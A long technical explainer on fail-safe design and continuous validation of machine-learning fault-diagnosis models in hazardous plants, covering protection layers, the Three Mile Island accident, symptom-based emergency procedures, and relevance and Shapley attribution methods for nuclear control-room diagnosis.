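# Fail-safe design and continuous validation of machine-learning decision support in plant control

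## Advice, protection layers and what fail-safe means

Decision support in plant control is software that diagnoses the condition of a hazardous plant, or recommends what to do about it, but leaves the decision to a person. The plants are nuclear reactors, chemical works, power stations and fuel depots, where a process that leaves its normal range can cause a fire, an explosion or a release of toxic or radioactive material. Older systems ran on rules hand-written by engineers. For newer ones, developers use machine learning to fit a statistical model to recorded or simulated examples of faults, and the model matches new sensor readings to one of those faults. Sometimes the match is wrong. A misdiagnosis is a wrong statement by a model or an operator about what is happening in the plant, or a failure to notice a fault.

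Anyone who installs such a model has to limit the damage from its misdiagnoses and find a way to check its decisions for as long as it is in use. Operators also need to know what to do when the software marks certain measurements as decisive. All of this depends on what else can prevent a bad diagnosis from causing an accident, so this section starts with the plant.

### The plant and its layers

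For example, a stirred steel vessel may hold a chemical reaction that gives off heat, with cooling water running through a jacket around it. Sensors measure temperature, pressure, level and flow. A controller compares the temperature with a target and adjusts the cooling valve. When a reading passes a warning limit, an alarm alerts the operators, who look for the cause and correct it. If the temperature keeps rising past a higher fixed limit, a trip (an automatic shutdown) cuts the feed without operator action. A relief valve may back up the trip, and a bund (a wall that catches spills) may surround the vessel.

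HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes most of this equipment in a guidance document written when parts of IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, were still drafts. According to HSE, companies install process control mainly for economic reasons and may not claim a dangerous failure rate for it below one per 100,000 hours, or roughly one every eleven years. The controller will therefore fail at some point in the plant's life, and the trip has to work when it does.

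Nuclear plants add physical barriers around the radioactive material: the fuel itself, its metal cladding, the pressure boundary of the cooling circuit and the containment building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the wider principle, defence in depth, in a 2024 safety report. Successive levels of protection prevent abnormal operation, control it when it happens, control the accidents that designers planned for, limit severe accidents, and reduce the harm from any radioactive release. Each level should work even if the one before it has failed.

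A diagnosis model runs alongside the alarms. It has no sensors of its own and reads copies of the plant's sensor values. It cannot operate valves, so its output goes to a screen and only the operator can act on it. In the IAEA's scheme, the model mostly supports the second level, the control of abnormal operation, although a wrong diagnosis can still influence operators when they move to the emergency procedures of the third. HSE classes expert systems as operator support tools. It treats direct control by any "deductive or learning system" as novel and expects the risk assessment to reflect that.

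### Informing, recommending, acting

Models differ in how much authority they have. If the cooling water in the example slows to a trickle, a model that informs displays "probable blockage in cooling line". A model that recommends also displays "reduce feed and open the standby line". A model that acts opens the standby line itself. The first two are decision support, and the third is automatic control.

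In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) argues that risk comes from this authority rather than from capability alone. The piece is opinion without data, written by a consultant with a long career in process automation, but the point is hard to dispute, because a mediocre model with access to the plant can overheat a reactor, whereas even a brilliant one without access can only mislead somebody. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), from the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, adds that people have less time to notice a fault and step in as software moves from informing decisions towards making them.

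However, if an operator accepts every recommendation, an advisory model in effect controls the plant, a role for which nobody has assessed it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that operators may come to trust a system so completely that nobody really verifies its output. This tendency to accept automated recommendations without enough checking is called automation bias.

### The ways a diagnosis can fail

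The same reactor serves to separate five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example | What the operators see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fault | A blockage cuts the cooling water; the model reports a faulty temperature sensor | A plausible diagnosis |
| Missed fault | The stirrer has lost its blades; the model reports normal operation | Nothing unusual |
| False alarm | The plant is healthy; the model reports a blockage | A plausible diagnosis |
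| Late answer | The model reports the blockage after the trip has already acted | A correct diagnosis of no use |
| No answer | The program crashes, or the model abstains | A blank panel or "no diagnosis" |

HSE uses the example of a stirrer that has lost its blades to explain why a measurement should be as direct as possible. The shaft keeps turning without the blades, so a speed sensor would not detect the fault, but a torque sensor would. A model whose only data on the stirrer is the shaft speed cannot detect the fault either, and more training data of the same kind will not fix this.

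Which model error does the most harm depends on how operators respond. A false alarm wastes their attention, and enough false alarms will teach them to ignore the panel. If the model misses a fault, operators are no worse off than they would be without it, provided they are still checking for faults themselves. Identifying the wrong fault is often worse than either, because it leads operators to the wrong remedy and gives them a reason to stop looking for the actual fault.

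In its 2016 safety guide on instrumentation and control, the IAEA suggests grouping software failures by how they look from outside the program. One group that is easy to forget is frozen output, where the screen keeps showing the last diagnosis while the plant changes, which looks to an operator exactly like a working model and a steady plant.

### Why fail-safe is easier to define for a valve

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leaves the plant in a safe state, or moves it towards one. A safe state is a condition, such as shut down and cooled, that the plant can hold without harm. For example, air pressure can hold a shut-off valve open against a spring, so that if the air or the signal fails, the spring closes the valve. The IAEA states the general rule that a loss of power, or any known kind of failure, should put the system in a predetermined condition already shown to be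 acceptable.

The rule works for the valve because its designers know how it fails and which position is safe. It does not always work, even for hardware. HSE points out that some processes need continued action to stay safe, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that stops the reaction. A power cut would remove this protection, so the plant needs backup supplies.

For an advisory model, the closest equivalent to a loss of air pressure is giving no advice. A watchdog timer, a device that reacts when a program stops sending a regular signal, can detect a crash and blank the display. Designers can also make the model abstain, or give no diagnosis, when its input or confidence fails a test. Giving no advice is safe if operators can run the plant without the model and can tell when it has stopped advising them. But operators who have relied on a model for years may be out of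 practice, and they may mistake a blank display for "no fault found".

A model can give a confident wrong answer while the power is on, the program runs on schedule, the watchdog receives its signal, and the output is in the right format, so nothing triggers a fail-safe mechanism such as a spring. There is also no safe default answer, because "normal" hides real faults and "shut down" has drawbacks of its own. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a model that recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each turbine trip leads to a reactor trip, and the reactor's protection systems have to work more often than intended.

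According to the IAEA, failures caused by mistakes in hardware or software design are "essentially unpredictable", and fail-safe design is not effective against them. The agency relies more on disciplined development, hazard analysis, defence in depth and diversity (doing the same job by different technical means). It was writing about conventional systems, but the argument seems at least as strong for a learned model, whose rules no engineer wrote down. For advice, "fail-safe" therefore has to describe the whole plant, including the model and the operators. The plant must still be able to reach a safe state whatever the model outputs and however people respond.

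### What counts as an independent layer

A protection layer is a device or procedure that can stop an accident by itself. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists the tests that engineers at the British regulator's laboratory apply before they give a layer any credit. The layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. It must be able to prevent the unsafe state alone, by detecting the hazard, deciding what to do and doing it. The plant must also have documents proving that the layer meets these requirements.

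A diagnosis model does not qualify as a protection layer, because at best it helps with detecting and deciding and leaves the action to someone else. It can still make the operators a better layer, but operators are hard to count as one because the same people run the process and guard against its failures. Chambers describes cases in which the regulator gives operators no credit as a layer, for instance when they rely on the control system's own sensor and alarm display or have other demands on their time. British fuel storage sites relied on operators for both roles during tank filling until the explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005, after which sites added a final electromechanical layer.

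Under the IAEA's strict definition for equipment, a system is functionally independent of another if it can complete its job whatever the other system does, and without any signal or data from it. One common way to achieve this is a one-way link, with only a transmitter on the protection side and only a receiver on the other. A diagnosis model can then read the trip's measurements but cannot change them.

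That closes the electronic path but leaves the human one open. In the example of the blocked cooling line, the model reports a faulty temperature sensor. An operator who believes the report has an understandable reason to override the high-temperature trip: to avoid shutting down a healthy plant over a bad instrument. Overrides are common enough that HSE expects sites to authorise, record and review them. Koelemij would forbid AI systems to change trip settings or bypass safeguards, which is sensible but doesn't stop a person from doing so on the software's advice. A better defence in this case is to compare the trip's own measurement with the control system's, as HSE also recommends. If readings from two separate sensors rise together, both are probably right.

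### A worked sum

Engineers measure the reliability of a protection layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. HSE applies this measure to systems that have to act no more than once a year. It treats 0.1 as typical for operators in a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care.

For a trip, the figure comes largely from hidden faults, such as a valve that has stuck without anyone knowing. Chambers gives the usual approximation:

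average probability of failure on demand = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the interval. A trip with 0.002 such failures a year and a yearly test gives a result of 0.001. Testing every second year doubles the result.

Now put a model into the plant. All the numbers that follow are invented. The plant has 4 abnormal events a year. The model misdiagnoses 1 in 50 of them, the operators miss 1 in 5 of its errors, and the trip fails 1 time in 1,000. Assume also that every misdiagnosis that gets past both the operators and the trip does harm. Then the expected number of harmful events is

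4 × 1/50 × 1/5 × 1/1,000 = 0.000016 a year,

or about one in 62,500 years. Next, suppose that acting on the advice also disables the trip, as in the override above. The last factor becomes 1, and the result is 0.016 a year, about one in 60 years. The model is no less accurate than before, the operators are no less careful and the trip is the same piece of hardware, yet the plant is a thousand times more dangerous.

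Most of the safety in this plant comes from the trip's independence, and a better model does not make up for losing it. If the model made a tenth as many errors but its advice still disabled the trip, harm would fall to 0.0016 a year, still a hundred times worse than the mediocre model with an independent trip. With the mediocre model, harm rises to about eleven times its original level even if acting on wrong advice disables the trip in only 1 case in 100. Complete automation bias, with operators who catch none of the model's errors, would raise harm only fivefold as long as the advice could not disable the trip.

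### Where the model's error rate comes from

The least certain number in the calculation is the model's 1 in 50 chance of misdiagnosis. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The plant's own history is little help, because at the invented rates the model would make only one misdiagnosis every twelve or thirteen years. Tests on simulated faults give an estimate, but only of how the model performs on the simulator.

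The true rate can also change. As pumps wear, technicians replace instruments and raw material comes from a new supplier, the training data gradually stop representing the plant, a problem called drift. Continuous validation addresses drift by repeatedly checking, during operation, that the model still performs as its approval assumed. Conventional practice ends validation earlier. In the IAEA guide, for example, system validation ends when installation is complete, and maintenance and surveillance follow.

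Continuous validation concerns a model's record over many diagnoses. For a single diagnosis, an operator may have an attribution method, which gives each input variable a share of the responsibility for the model's output. Inputs with large shares are called high-relevance variables. If the model reports a faulty temperature sensor and most of the share goes to the cooling-water flow, the operator at least knows which gauge to read next. The share describes how the model reached its output, and the gauge itself may be wrong. In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC doubted that anyone could yet interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs, so an operator has reason to treat the share as a hint about where to look.

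## Three Mile Island, 1979: how a misdiagnosis defeated an automatic safeguard

The hypothetical plant in the worked example lost most of its safety when an operator believed a wrong diagnosis and disabled the trip. Something similar happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear power reactor in Pennsylvania, though no software was advising the operators. They concluded that the reactor's cooling system held too much water when it was actually losing water fast. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

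Two official bodies reconstructed the accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began sending bulletins to other plants within days, and a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny reported in October 1979.

### The sequence

Water in a reactor of this type carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. The water that touches the core stays liquid at about 600°F (315°C) because it is under high pressure. A tank called the pressurizer maintains that pressure. It holds water with a cushion of steam above it, the only steam the reactor's cooling system should contain. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure rises too high.

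The times below come from the preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). The Kemeny Commission's times differ from them slightly.

| Time from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The water supply to the steam generators fails and the turbine trips |
| 3–6 s | The relief valve opens at 2,255 psi |
| 9–12 s | The reactor trips on high pressure |
| 12–15 s | Pressure falls to 2,205 psi; the relief valve should have closed, but sticks open |
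| 1 min | The pressurizer level starts to rise rapidly |
| 2 min | Pressure reaches 1,600 psi and emergency injection starts automatically |
| 4 min 30 s | Operators stop one injection pump |
| 6 min | Water in the cooling system starts to boil |
| 10 min 30 s | Operators stop a second injection pump |
| 11–12 min | Operators restart injection, then run it intermittently |
| 1 h 15 min to 1 h 40 min | Operators stop the main coolant pumps |
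| 1 h 45 min to 2 h | The core starts to overheat |
| 2.3 h | An operator closes a second valve in the relief line and stops the leak |

The operators did not know about the leak because they took a dark lamp on the control panel to mean that the valve had closed. The Kemeny Commission explained that the lamp showed whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that held it open, and the lamp went dark when that signal stopped. Like the speed sensor on a stirrer without blades, the lamp was an indirect measurement.

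A separate fault occupied the operators in the first minutes. Backup pumps for the steam generators had started as designed, but the valves downstream of the pumps were closed, so no water reached the generators until an operator opened the valves eight minutes into the accident.

Meanwhile the pressurizer level kept rising and went off the scale. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small change in water volume causes a large swing in pressure. With the level high and more water coming in, they thought the plant needed less injection, so they reduced it.

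### Why the level rose while water was escaping

Reactor vessels of this design had no water-level instrument. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody needed one, and the staff assumed that enough water in the pressurizer meant the core was covered.

A simple volume balance shows when that assumption holds. Let W be the volume of liquid water in the whole system, L the volume of the vessel and pipes outside the pressurizer, and S the volume of steam in that vessel and those pipes. Ignoring changes in the water's density,

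water in the pressurizer = W − L + S

In normal operation S is zero and L never changes, so the level follows W exactly. Once water boils in the vessel and pipes, S grows and the steam pushes liquid up into the pressurizer. As an invented example, suppose L is 300 cubic metres and W starts at 320, which puts 20 in the pressurizer. The leak then removes 30 cubic metres of water while 40 cubic metres of steam form in the vessel and pipes. The pressurizer now holds 290 − 300 + 40 = 30 cubic metres of water. Its level has risen by half, although the system has lost almost a tenth of its water.

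The level started rising about five minutes before the water began to boil, so boiling does not explain the whole rise. The open valve was lowering the pressure at the top of the tank and drawing water upwards, and the coolant probably warmed and expanded as the steam generators ran dry. Even before the boiling, a rising level was poor evidence of a full system. The gauge may have been accurate throughout, but the level in that one tank no longer indicated how much water was over the core.

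### The evidence against the diagnosis

Pressure and temperature on the same control panel pointed to a leak. The useful quantity is the margin to boiling, known as subcooling:

subcooling = boiling temperature at the current pressure − measured coolant temperature

Fifteen seconds into the accident, the pressure was 2,147 psi. Water boils at about 646°F at that pressure, according to standard steam tables, and the water leaving the core was at 611°F, 35°F below boiling. At six minutes, the pressure had fallen to 1,350 psi, which lowered the boiling point to about 584°F, the temperature of the water leaving the core. From 20 minutes to an hour, the system stayed at the boiling point.

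There were other signs. Pressure had fallen far enough to start the emergency injection, which is hard to reconcile with an overfilled system. Fifteen minutes into the accident, the safety disk burst on the tank that collected the relief valve's discharge. The pipe leading from the valve was hot, but operators told the Kemeny Commission that the valve had been leaking before the accident, so a hot pipe seemed normal to them. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, which probably made these signs harder to connect.

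Operators at another plant had already made much the same mistake, so the accident cannot be blamed only on the crew at Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and operators there also reduced injection as the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was running at low power and they found the valve in time. A warning about the incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Both crews had learned to judge the state of the whole system by the pressurizer level, and had not been taught when that level is misleading.

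A learned model connected to the same panel would have received the same valve signal and level reading as the operators. It might have given more weight to pressure and temperature than they did, depending on its training examples, but no evidence from 1979 shows whether it would have.

### What limited the harm

The automatic trip had stopped the nuclear chain reaction within 12 seconds, before anyone had formed a diagnosis. After shutdown, the used fuel kept giving off heat, called decay heat. This was enough to melt part of the uncovered core, but it was a small fraction of the heat produced at full power. The containment building also held, even when the pressure inside suddenly rose by 28 psi about ten hours into the accident.

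However, the containment did not seal automatically when emergency injection started, and a pump that came on by itself moved radioactive water into a neighbouring building. NRC investigators identified gas escaping from this water as the main source of the release. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. It also estimates that nobody at the site boundary could have received as much as 100 millirem, and it reports no detectable health effects. The reactor never ran again, and removing its fuel took until 1990.

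Emergency injection, unlike the reactor trip and the containment, depended on the operators being right about the leak, because they could switch it off. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have remained minor if the operators had left the injection pumps running, even without finding the stuck valve.

### Rules that do not ask for a diagnosis

Eight days after the accident, the NRC told plants with reactors from the same manufacturer to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety systems. Once low pressure had started high-pressure injection, operators could stop it only if both pumps of the separate low-pressure system were delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes, or if high-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point. If that margin later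 fell below 50°F, they had to restart injection. The NRC also said that operators should not rely on pressurizer level alone.

On 28 March, the operators stopped the first pump when injection had been running for only two and a half minutes. The rule would have required them to leave the pump on, regardless of their diagnosis or the level gauge reading.

Automation can contain the same mistaken assumption as its operators, and then it fails in the same accident. Some reactors built by Westinghouse, another manufacturer, started injection automatically only when pressure and pressurizer level were both low. In a leak like the one at Three Mile Island the level goes up, so that logic might never have started injection. NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-06A (Revision No. 1)* (1979) had these plants set the level half of the logic permanently to "low", so that low pressure alone would start injection.

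The new rules needed correction because cold water at high pressure can crack a hot reactor vessel. Sixteen days after the first version, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) allowed operators to stop a safety system if its continued operation would make the plant unsafe. The amendment was necessary, but it again let operators rely on their own judgement. For the risk to the vessel, the NRC restricted that judgement by tying it to pressure and temperature limits.

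A second rule proved more seriously wrong and had to be reversed. In April the NRC had ordered plants to keep at least one main coolant pump per loop running after injection started, because the core damage had come after operators stopped the last pump. By July, new calculations from all three American manufacturers indicated that, for some small leaks, running pumps would push more water out through the break. The NRC's *Bulletins 79-05C & 79-06C* (1979) therefore required operators to stop all the pumps immediately when the reactor had tripped and low pressure had started injection. A fixed rule protects against a bad diagnosis during an accident, but if the analysis behind it is wrong, every plant that follows it will make the same mistake.

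### Emergency procedures based on symptoms

Before the accident, emergency procedures were mostly event-based. Operators had to identify the type of accident, such as a broken pipe or a lost water supply, before they could choose the matching instructions. If they misidentified it, they could harm the plant even while following the instructions correctly.

Symptom-based procedures start from measured conditions and are organized around a short list of critical safety functions, which are needed to cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material. Westinghouse's version has six: keeping the chain reaction shut down, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel and its piping, protecting the containment, and keeping enough water in the system. Operators check them in that order against limits on measured values. If a value is out of range, they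 follow the instructions for restoring that function, whether or not they know the cause.

Symptom-based procedures also cover accidents that nobody planned for. NEI Magazine explains that the emergency procedures for American boiling-water reactors, which are also symptom-based, are not limited to accidents that engineers have modelled, so they apply even to sequences that calculations rate as very unlikely.

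Diagnosis is still useful. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes two tracks of procedures at Point Lepreau, a Canadian nuclear plant. One has specific procedures for upsets whose cause the operators recognise. The other includes cases where critical safety parameters are outside their limits. Operators can use the more exact instructions when they know the cause, and can still protect the core when they don't.

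The NRC's *Task HF4* records a December 1982 requirement that every American plant submit a package showing how it would upgrade its emergency procedures.

### Displays of safety parameters

Operators can follow a rule about subcooling only if they can see how far the coolant is from boiling. In April 1979 the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safeguards recommended that control rooms display this at all times. In its recommendations, attached to the NRC bulletin of 21 April, the committee noted that it could be worked out from existing pressure and temperature instruments and ordinary steam tables. The committee also wanted operators to see the full range of the temperature sensors at the core exit. At Three Mile Island, the reading for the water leaving the core had gone off the scale within 14 minutes of starting to climb.

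The 1982 requirements included a safety parameter display system, a screen that gathers the few values needed to judge the critical safety functions. The screen shows the plant's state without naming an accident, so it cannot present a wrong diagnosis. Its values can still be wrong if a sensor fails, which is why checking sensors against physics matters as much for a plain display as for a learned model.

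### What this does to a wrong adviser, and what it costs

Under the injection rule, whether operators may stop the pumps depends on pressure, temperature, flow and time, not on which accident they think is happening. The pumps must keep running until these measurements meet the rule's conditions, even if a colleague, a consultant on the telephone or a diagnosis model concludes that the system is overfilled, or an attribution display marks pressurizer level as decisive. In general, a diagnosis may start protection or guide repairs, but should not be able to switch protection off.

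In terms of the earlier sum, this rule keeps bad advice from disabling the trip. It is weaker than a one-way electronic link because it depends on operators following it, and they can still switch off the pumps. Bad advice can also do harm that the rule doesn't prevent, for example by delaying the search for a leaking valve.

Caution takes time. Operators have to work through the checks in order, even when an experienced person has recognised the fault at a glance, and injection may run for at least 20 minutes after a brief dip in pressure that needed much less. Meanwhile, the pressurizer may fill, and the cold water strains the vessel.

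The symptom-based rules' loss of precision is harder to repair. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical review of the new approach, found it promising in theory but raised the concern that quite different accidents can share symptoms. For example, a broken pipe and a broken steam-generator tube can both start with falling pressure. Operators need to keep water going in after a pipe break, but after a tube break they eventually have to lower the pressure and stop injection, because the pumps are driving radioactive water through the break into the steam system. At some point they need a good diagnosis, from a person or a model, to tell which accident it is. The symptom-based rules give them time to make that diagnosis while the core stays covered.

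## Diagnosis models with variable attribution for nuclear control rooms

Seung Jun Lee's group at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea builds neural networks for the diagnosis that symptom-based rules still leave to operators, and adds explanations to help operators judge the result.

The group works mainly on abnormal events, such as a leaking pipe or a stuck valve, which operators try to correct before the reactor trips. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency check algorithm for validation and re-diagnosis*, explain why these events are hard to identify. The APR-1400, a Korean reactor design, has seven emergency procedures but 82 for abnormal events, divided by cause into 224 sub-procedures. Several procedures can share a symptom, and one fault can set off several alarms at once.

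### Four models and their accuracy

Real plants have few records of abnormal events, so developers train these networks on simulator data. They inject a malfunction of a chosen size, record the simulated plant's variables for about a minute and label the recording with the event. After training, the network uses new readings to score each event in its training set, and the highest-scoring event is the diagnosis.

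Three of the models in the table below come from UNIST. Kim and colleagues built a network that chooses the procedure first and then the sub-procedure. *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI* (Shin and Lee, 2024) tested its model on noisy data. *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) combined the diagnosis with a map of the plant's functions. The fourth model, from *Abnormal State Diagnosis and Operator-centered Explanation Using XAI-based Deep Learning* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2023), was developed at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute and Chosun University. None of the four studies tested its model with operators.

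| Study | Simulator | Abnormal events | Variables | Accuracy | Attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3KEYMASTER | 19 | 2,829 | 98.3% and 99.2% (two versions) | None |
| Shin and Lee | Generic two-loop reactor | 15 | 391 | 85.8% with 5% noise | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Shin and colleagues | 3KEYMASTER | 15 | 391 | 99.98% | Layer-wise relevance propagation, filtered by the map |
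| Koo and colleagues | Compact Nuclear Simulator | 12 | 41 | 94.4% | Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients |

The high accuracies come from test events that closely resemble the training events. Kim and colleagues varied each malfunction in small steps and kept every fifth recording for the test, so most test cases probably had near neighbours in the training set. Accuracy was lower when the test data were noisier than the training data. Shin and Lee trained their network on data with at most 1% random noise, and it got about one diagnosis in seven wrong when tested with 5%.

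A network of this kind also cannot identify an event that is missing from its training set. Its last step, softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 across the known events. The network therefore labels an unfamiliar fault as one of the known events, sometimes with a high score. *Multi-Abnormality Attention Diagnosis Model Using One-vs-Rest Classifier in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2023), another UNIST paper, uses a separate model to address the related problem of two simultaneous faults.

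### From a diagnosis to a marked plant map

The attribution in the UNIST studies comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the score of the diagnosed event and works backwards through the network's layers. Each unit, a node that combines several numbers into one, passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ [ aⱼwⱼᵢ / (Σₖ aₖwₖᵢ + ε) ] × Rᵢ

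Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, aⱼ is its output, wⱼᵢ is the weight of its connection to unit i in the next layer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The last step assigns relevance to the plant variables.

Shin and colleagues keep only the positive contributions. This simplifies the display but removes any reading that counted against the diagnosis, which an operator would want to see. They then rescale the scores so the highest is 1. Some variable will therefore always look decisive, even if the original scores were nearly equal.

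The raw result was too scattered to use. For a leak in the component cooling water system, relevance was strongest in the right place, but other parts of the plant also showed relevance for no clear reason. To reduce this scatter, Shin and colleagues used multilevel flow modelling, which describes a plant by what its parts do with mass and energy, such as storing or transporting them. Their model links 30 systems through three energy flows and three mass flows.

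For each event, the affected function is set to "high" or "low", and software traces the possible consequences through the plant as a tree of paths. The software takes the highest relevance score in each system, adds these scores along every path, and shows only the systems on the path with the largest total. Red markers show those systems on a plant overview, with larger markers for higher relevance. An operator who selects a system sees trends of its high-relevance variables.

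Shin and colleagues give three examples, all with a correct diagnosis.

| Event | Systems in the procedure's entry symptoms | Top systems before filtering | Top systems on the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | Pressurizer, reactor coolant system, volume control tank, charging system | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressurizer |
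| Loss of seal water to a reactor coolant pump | Reactor coolant pump | Moisture and reheat steam, reactor, reactor coolant pump | Volume control tank, reactor, reactor coolant pump |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Exhaust hood of the low-pressure turbine, condensate system | Essential service water, condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater | Circulating water, condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater |

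The filter removed the essential service water system from two of the three displays, on the grounds that it would confuse operators. But if the network relied on that system to recognise a tube leak, it may have learned a quirk of the simulator. The people who depend on the network should know about this, and hiding the system makes the explanation look better without changing the model.

In *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, Li and Groth (2026) distinguish plausible explanations from valid ones. Two models can reach the same correct diagnosis, one through the actual fault mechanism and the other through an accidental correlation, and an explanation can look coherent while misrepresenting what the model computed. The paper is a perspective piece without an experiment. Li and Groth favour flow models for giving diagnoses physical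 meaning, but note that building them requires expert knowledge.

A more serious weakness is that the software traces its paths from the event the network has diagnosed. If the diagnosis is wrong, the display will still show the best path for that event, giving a physically sensible account of something that isn't happening. The scoring also favors longer paths, because their totals include more systems. The map might be more useful as an alarm that shows how much relevance falls outside every path, but Shin and colleagues did not test this.

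### Shapley values, step by step

Other nuclear researchers explain diagnoses with Shapley values, and the UNIST group tried a Shapley-based method in earlier work on ten plant states. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it to machine learning as SHAP, in which the players are the input variables and the winnings are the rise in the model's score.

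The calculation needs a baseline, a set of reference readings such as those of normal full-power operation. For any set S of variables, let v(S) be the model's score when the variables in S have their current values and all the others have baseline values. Now switch the variables from baseline to current values one at a time, in some order, and note how much each switch changes the score. A variable's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For variable i out of n,

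φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S. The shares of all the variables add up to the total rise in the score from the baseline.

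As an invented example, suppose two redundant sensors, A and B, measure the level in the same tank. Either one alone raises the score for "tank overfilled" by 0.8, and the second adds nothing once the first is in. There are two possible orders. Sensor A contributes 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so

φ(A) = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4

Sensor B also gets 0.4. If the display flags every variable with a share of at least 0.5, it will flag neither sensor, although the diagnosis depends entirely on the level. With four such sensors, each share would fall to 0.2. Nuclear plants duplicate their most important measurements, so a fixed threshold is most likely to miss these measurements. A simple remedy is to add the shares of sensors that measure the same thing before applying the threshold, which gives 0.8 here.

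The shares also don't show how the variables work together. If instead neither sensor raises the score alone but both together raise it by 0.8, each sensor still gets 0.4, because whichever is added second gets the full 0.8. The display would look the same in both cases, even though the diagnosis would hold after the loss of one sensor in the first case and fail in the second.

### What a high-relevance flag means

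A flag on a variable means that its current reading, compared with the baseline, substantially raised the model's score for this diagnosis. The reading may come from a broken sensor, in which case the flag points to the source of a misdiagnosis. The flag doesn't show whether the sensor is faulty. Determining that requires other evidence, such as the physical checks that Argonne National Laboratory has developed.

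Operators may also read a flag as the location of the fault. In the condenser example, the network relied partly on a rising temperature at the inlet of the low-pressure feedwater heater, which is probably a consequence of the poor vacuum. Shin and colleagues call the marked systems "diagnostic causes", meaning reasons for the diagnosis, but a hurried operator could easily take them for causes of the event. Li and Groth want diagnostic systems to separate initiating causes from symptoms. They also report that a method based on causal graphs still has trouble locating root causes, despite strong results in nuclear simulations.

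An unflagged variable can still matter to safety. The network learns to distinguish the events in its training set, so a symptom common to many of them may receive little attribution. Falling pressure, for example, hardly helps to tell a pipe break from a tube break, but it is one of the first things an operator needs to know.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a variable is flagged. Suppose the score rises by 0.02 for each percentage point of tank level, and the level is now 80%. The level's attribution is 0.6 against a full-power baseline of 50%, which passes the threshold of 0.5, but only 0.2 against a low-power baseline of 70%. Both values are correct for their baseline, so a display should show which baseline it uses and update it when the plant changes operating mode.

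General-purpose programs calculate attributions from a random sample of orders or sets, because an exact calculation for 391 variables would need 2³⁹¹ sets, a number with 118 digits. The scores therefore depend partly on chance. If a program sampled only ten orders in the two-sensor example, A would pass the threshold whenever it came first in seven or more of them. This would happen in about 17% of runs, and B would pass equally often, so in roughly a third of runs the display would flag only one of the two identical sensors, at random. With a thousand orders, this would almost never happen. Developers can check how stable their flags are by repeating the calculation on the same readings. LRP does not sample, so its scores repeat exactly, although they depend on the propagation rule.

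### Published criticisms and replies

The best-known critique concerns the artificial inputs that the calculation feeds to the model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that switching variables one at a time creates combinations that may never occur. In the example, the score for sensor A alone comes from an input in which one level sensor reads high and its twin reads normal. A plant with healthy sensors never produces that input, and training may not have determined how the model responds to it.

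One reply is to fill in the missing variables with realistic values. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) estimate likely values for them from the variables already switched. If A reads high, the method fills in a high value for B too.

This repair has a side effect, which Kumar and colleagues also discuss. Suppose the model uses only A and ignores B. When B reads high, the method treats A as high too, and the score rises by 0.8. B then gets 0.4 for a diagnosis it did not affect. For this reason, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) defend the original switching in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat attribution as a question about what causes the model's output, and the cause is the inputs it receives, whether or not their combination is realistic.

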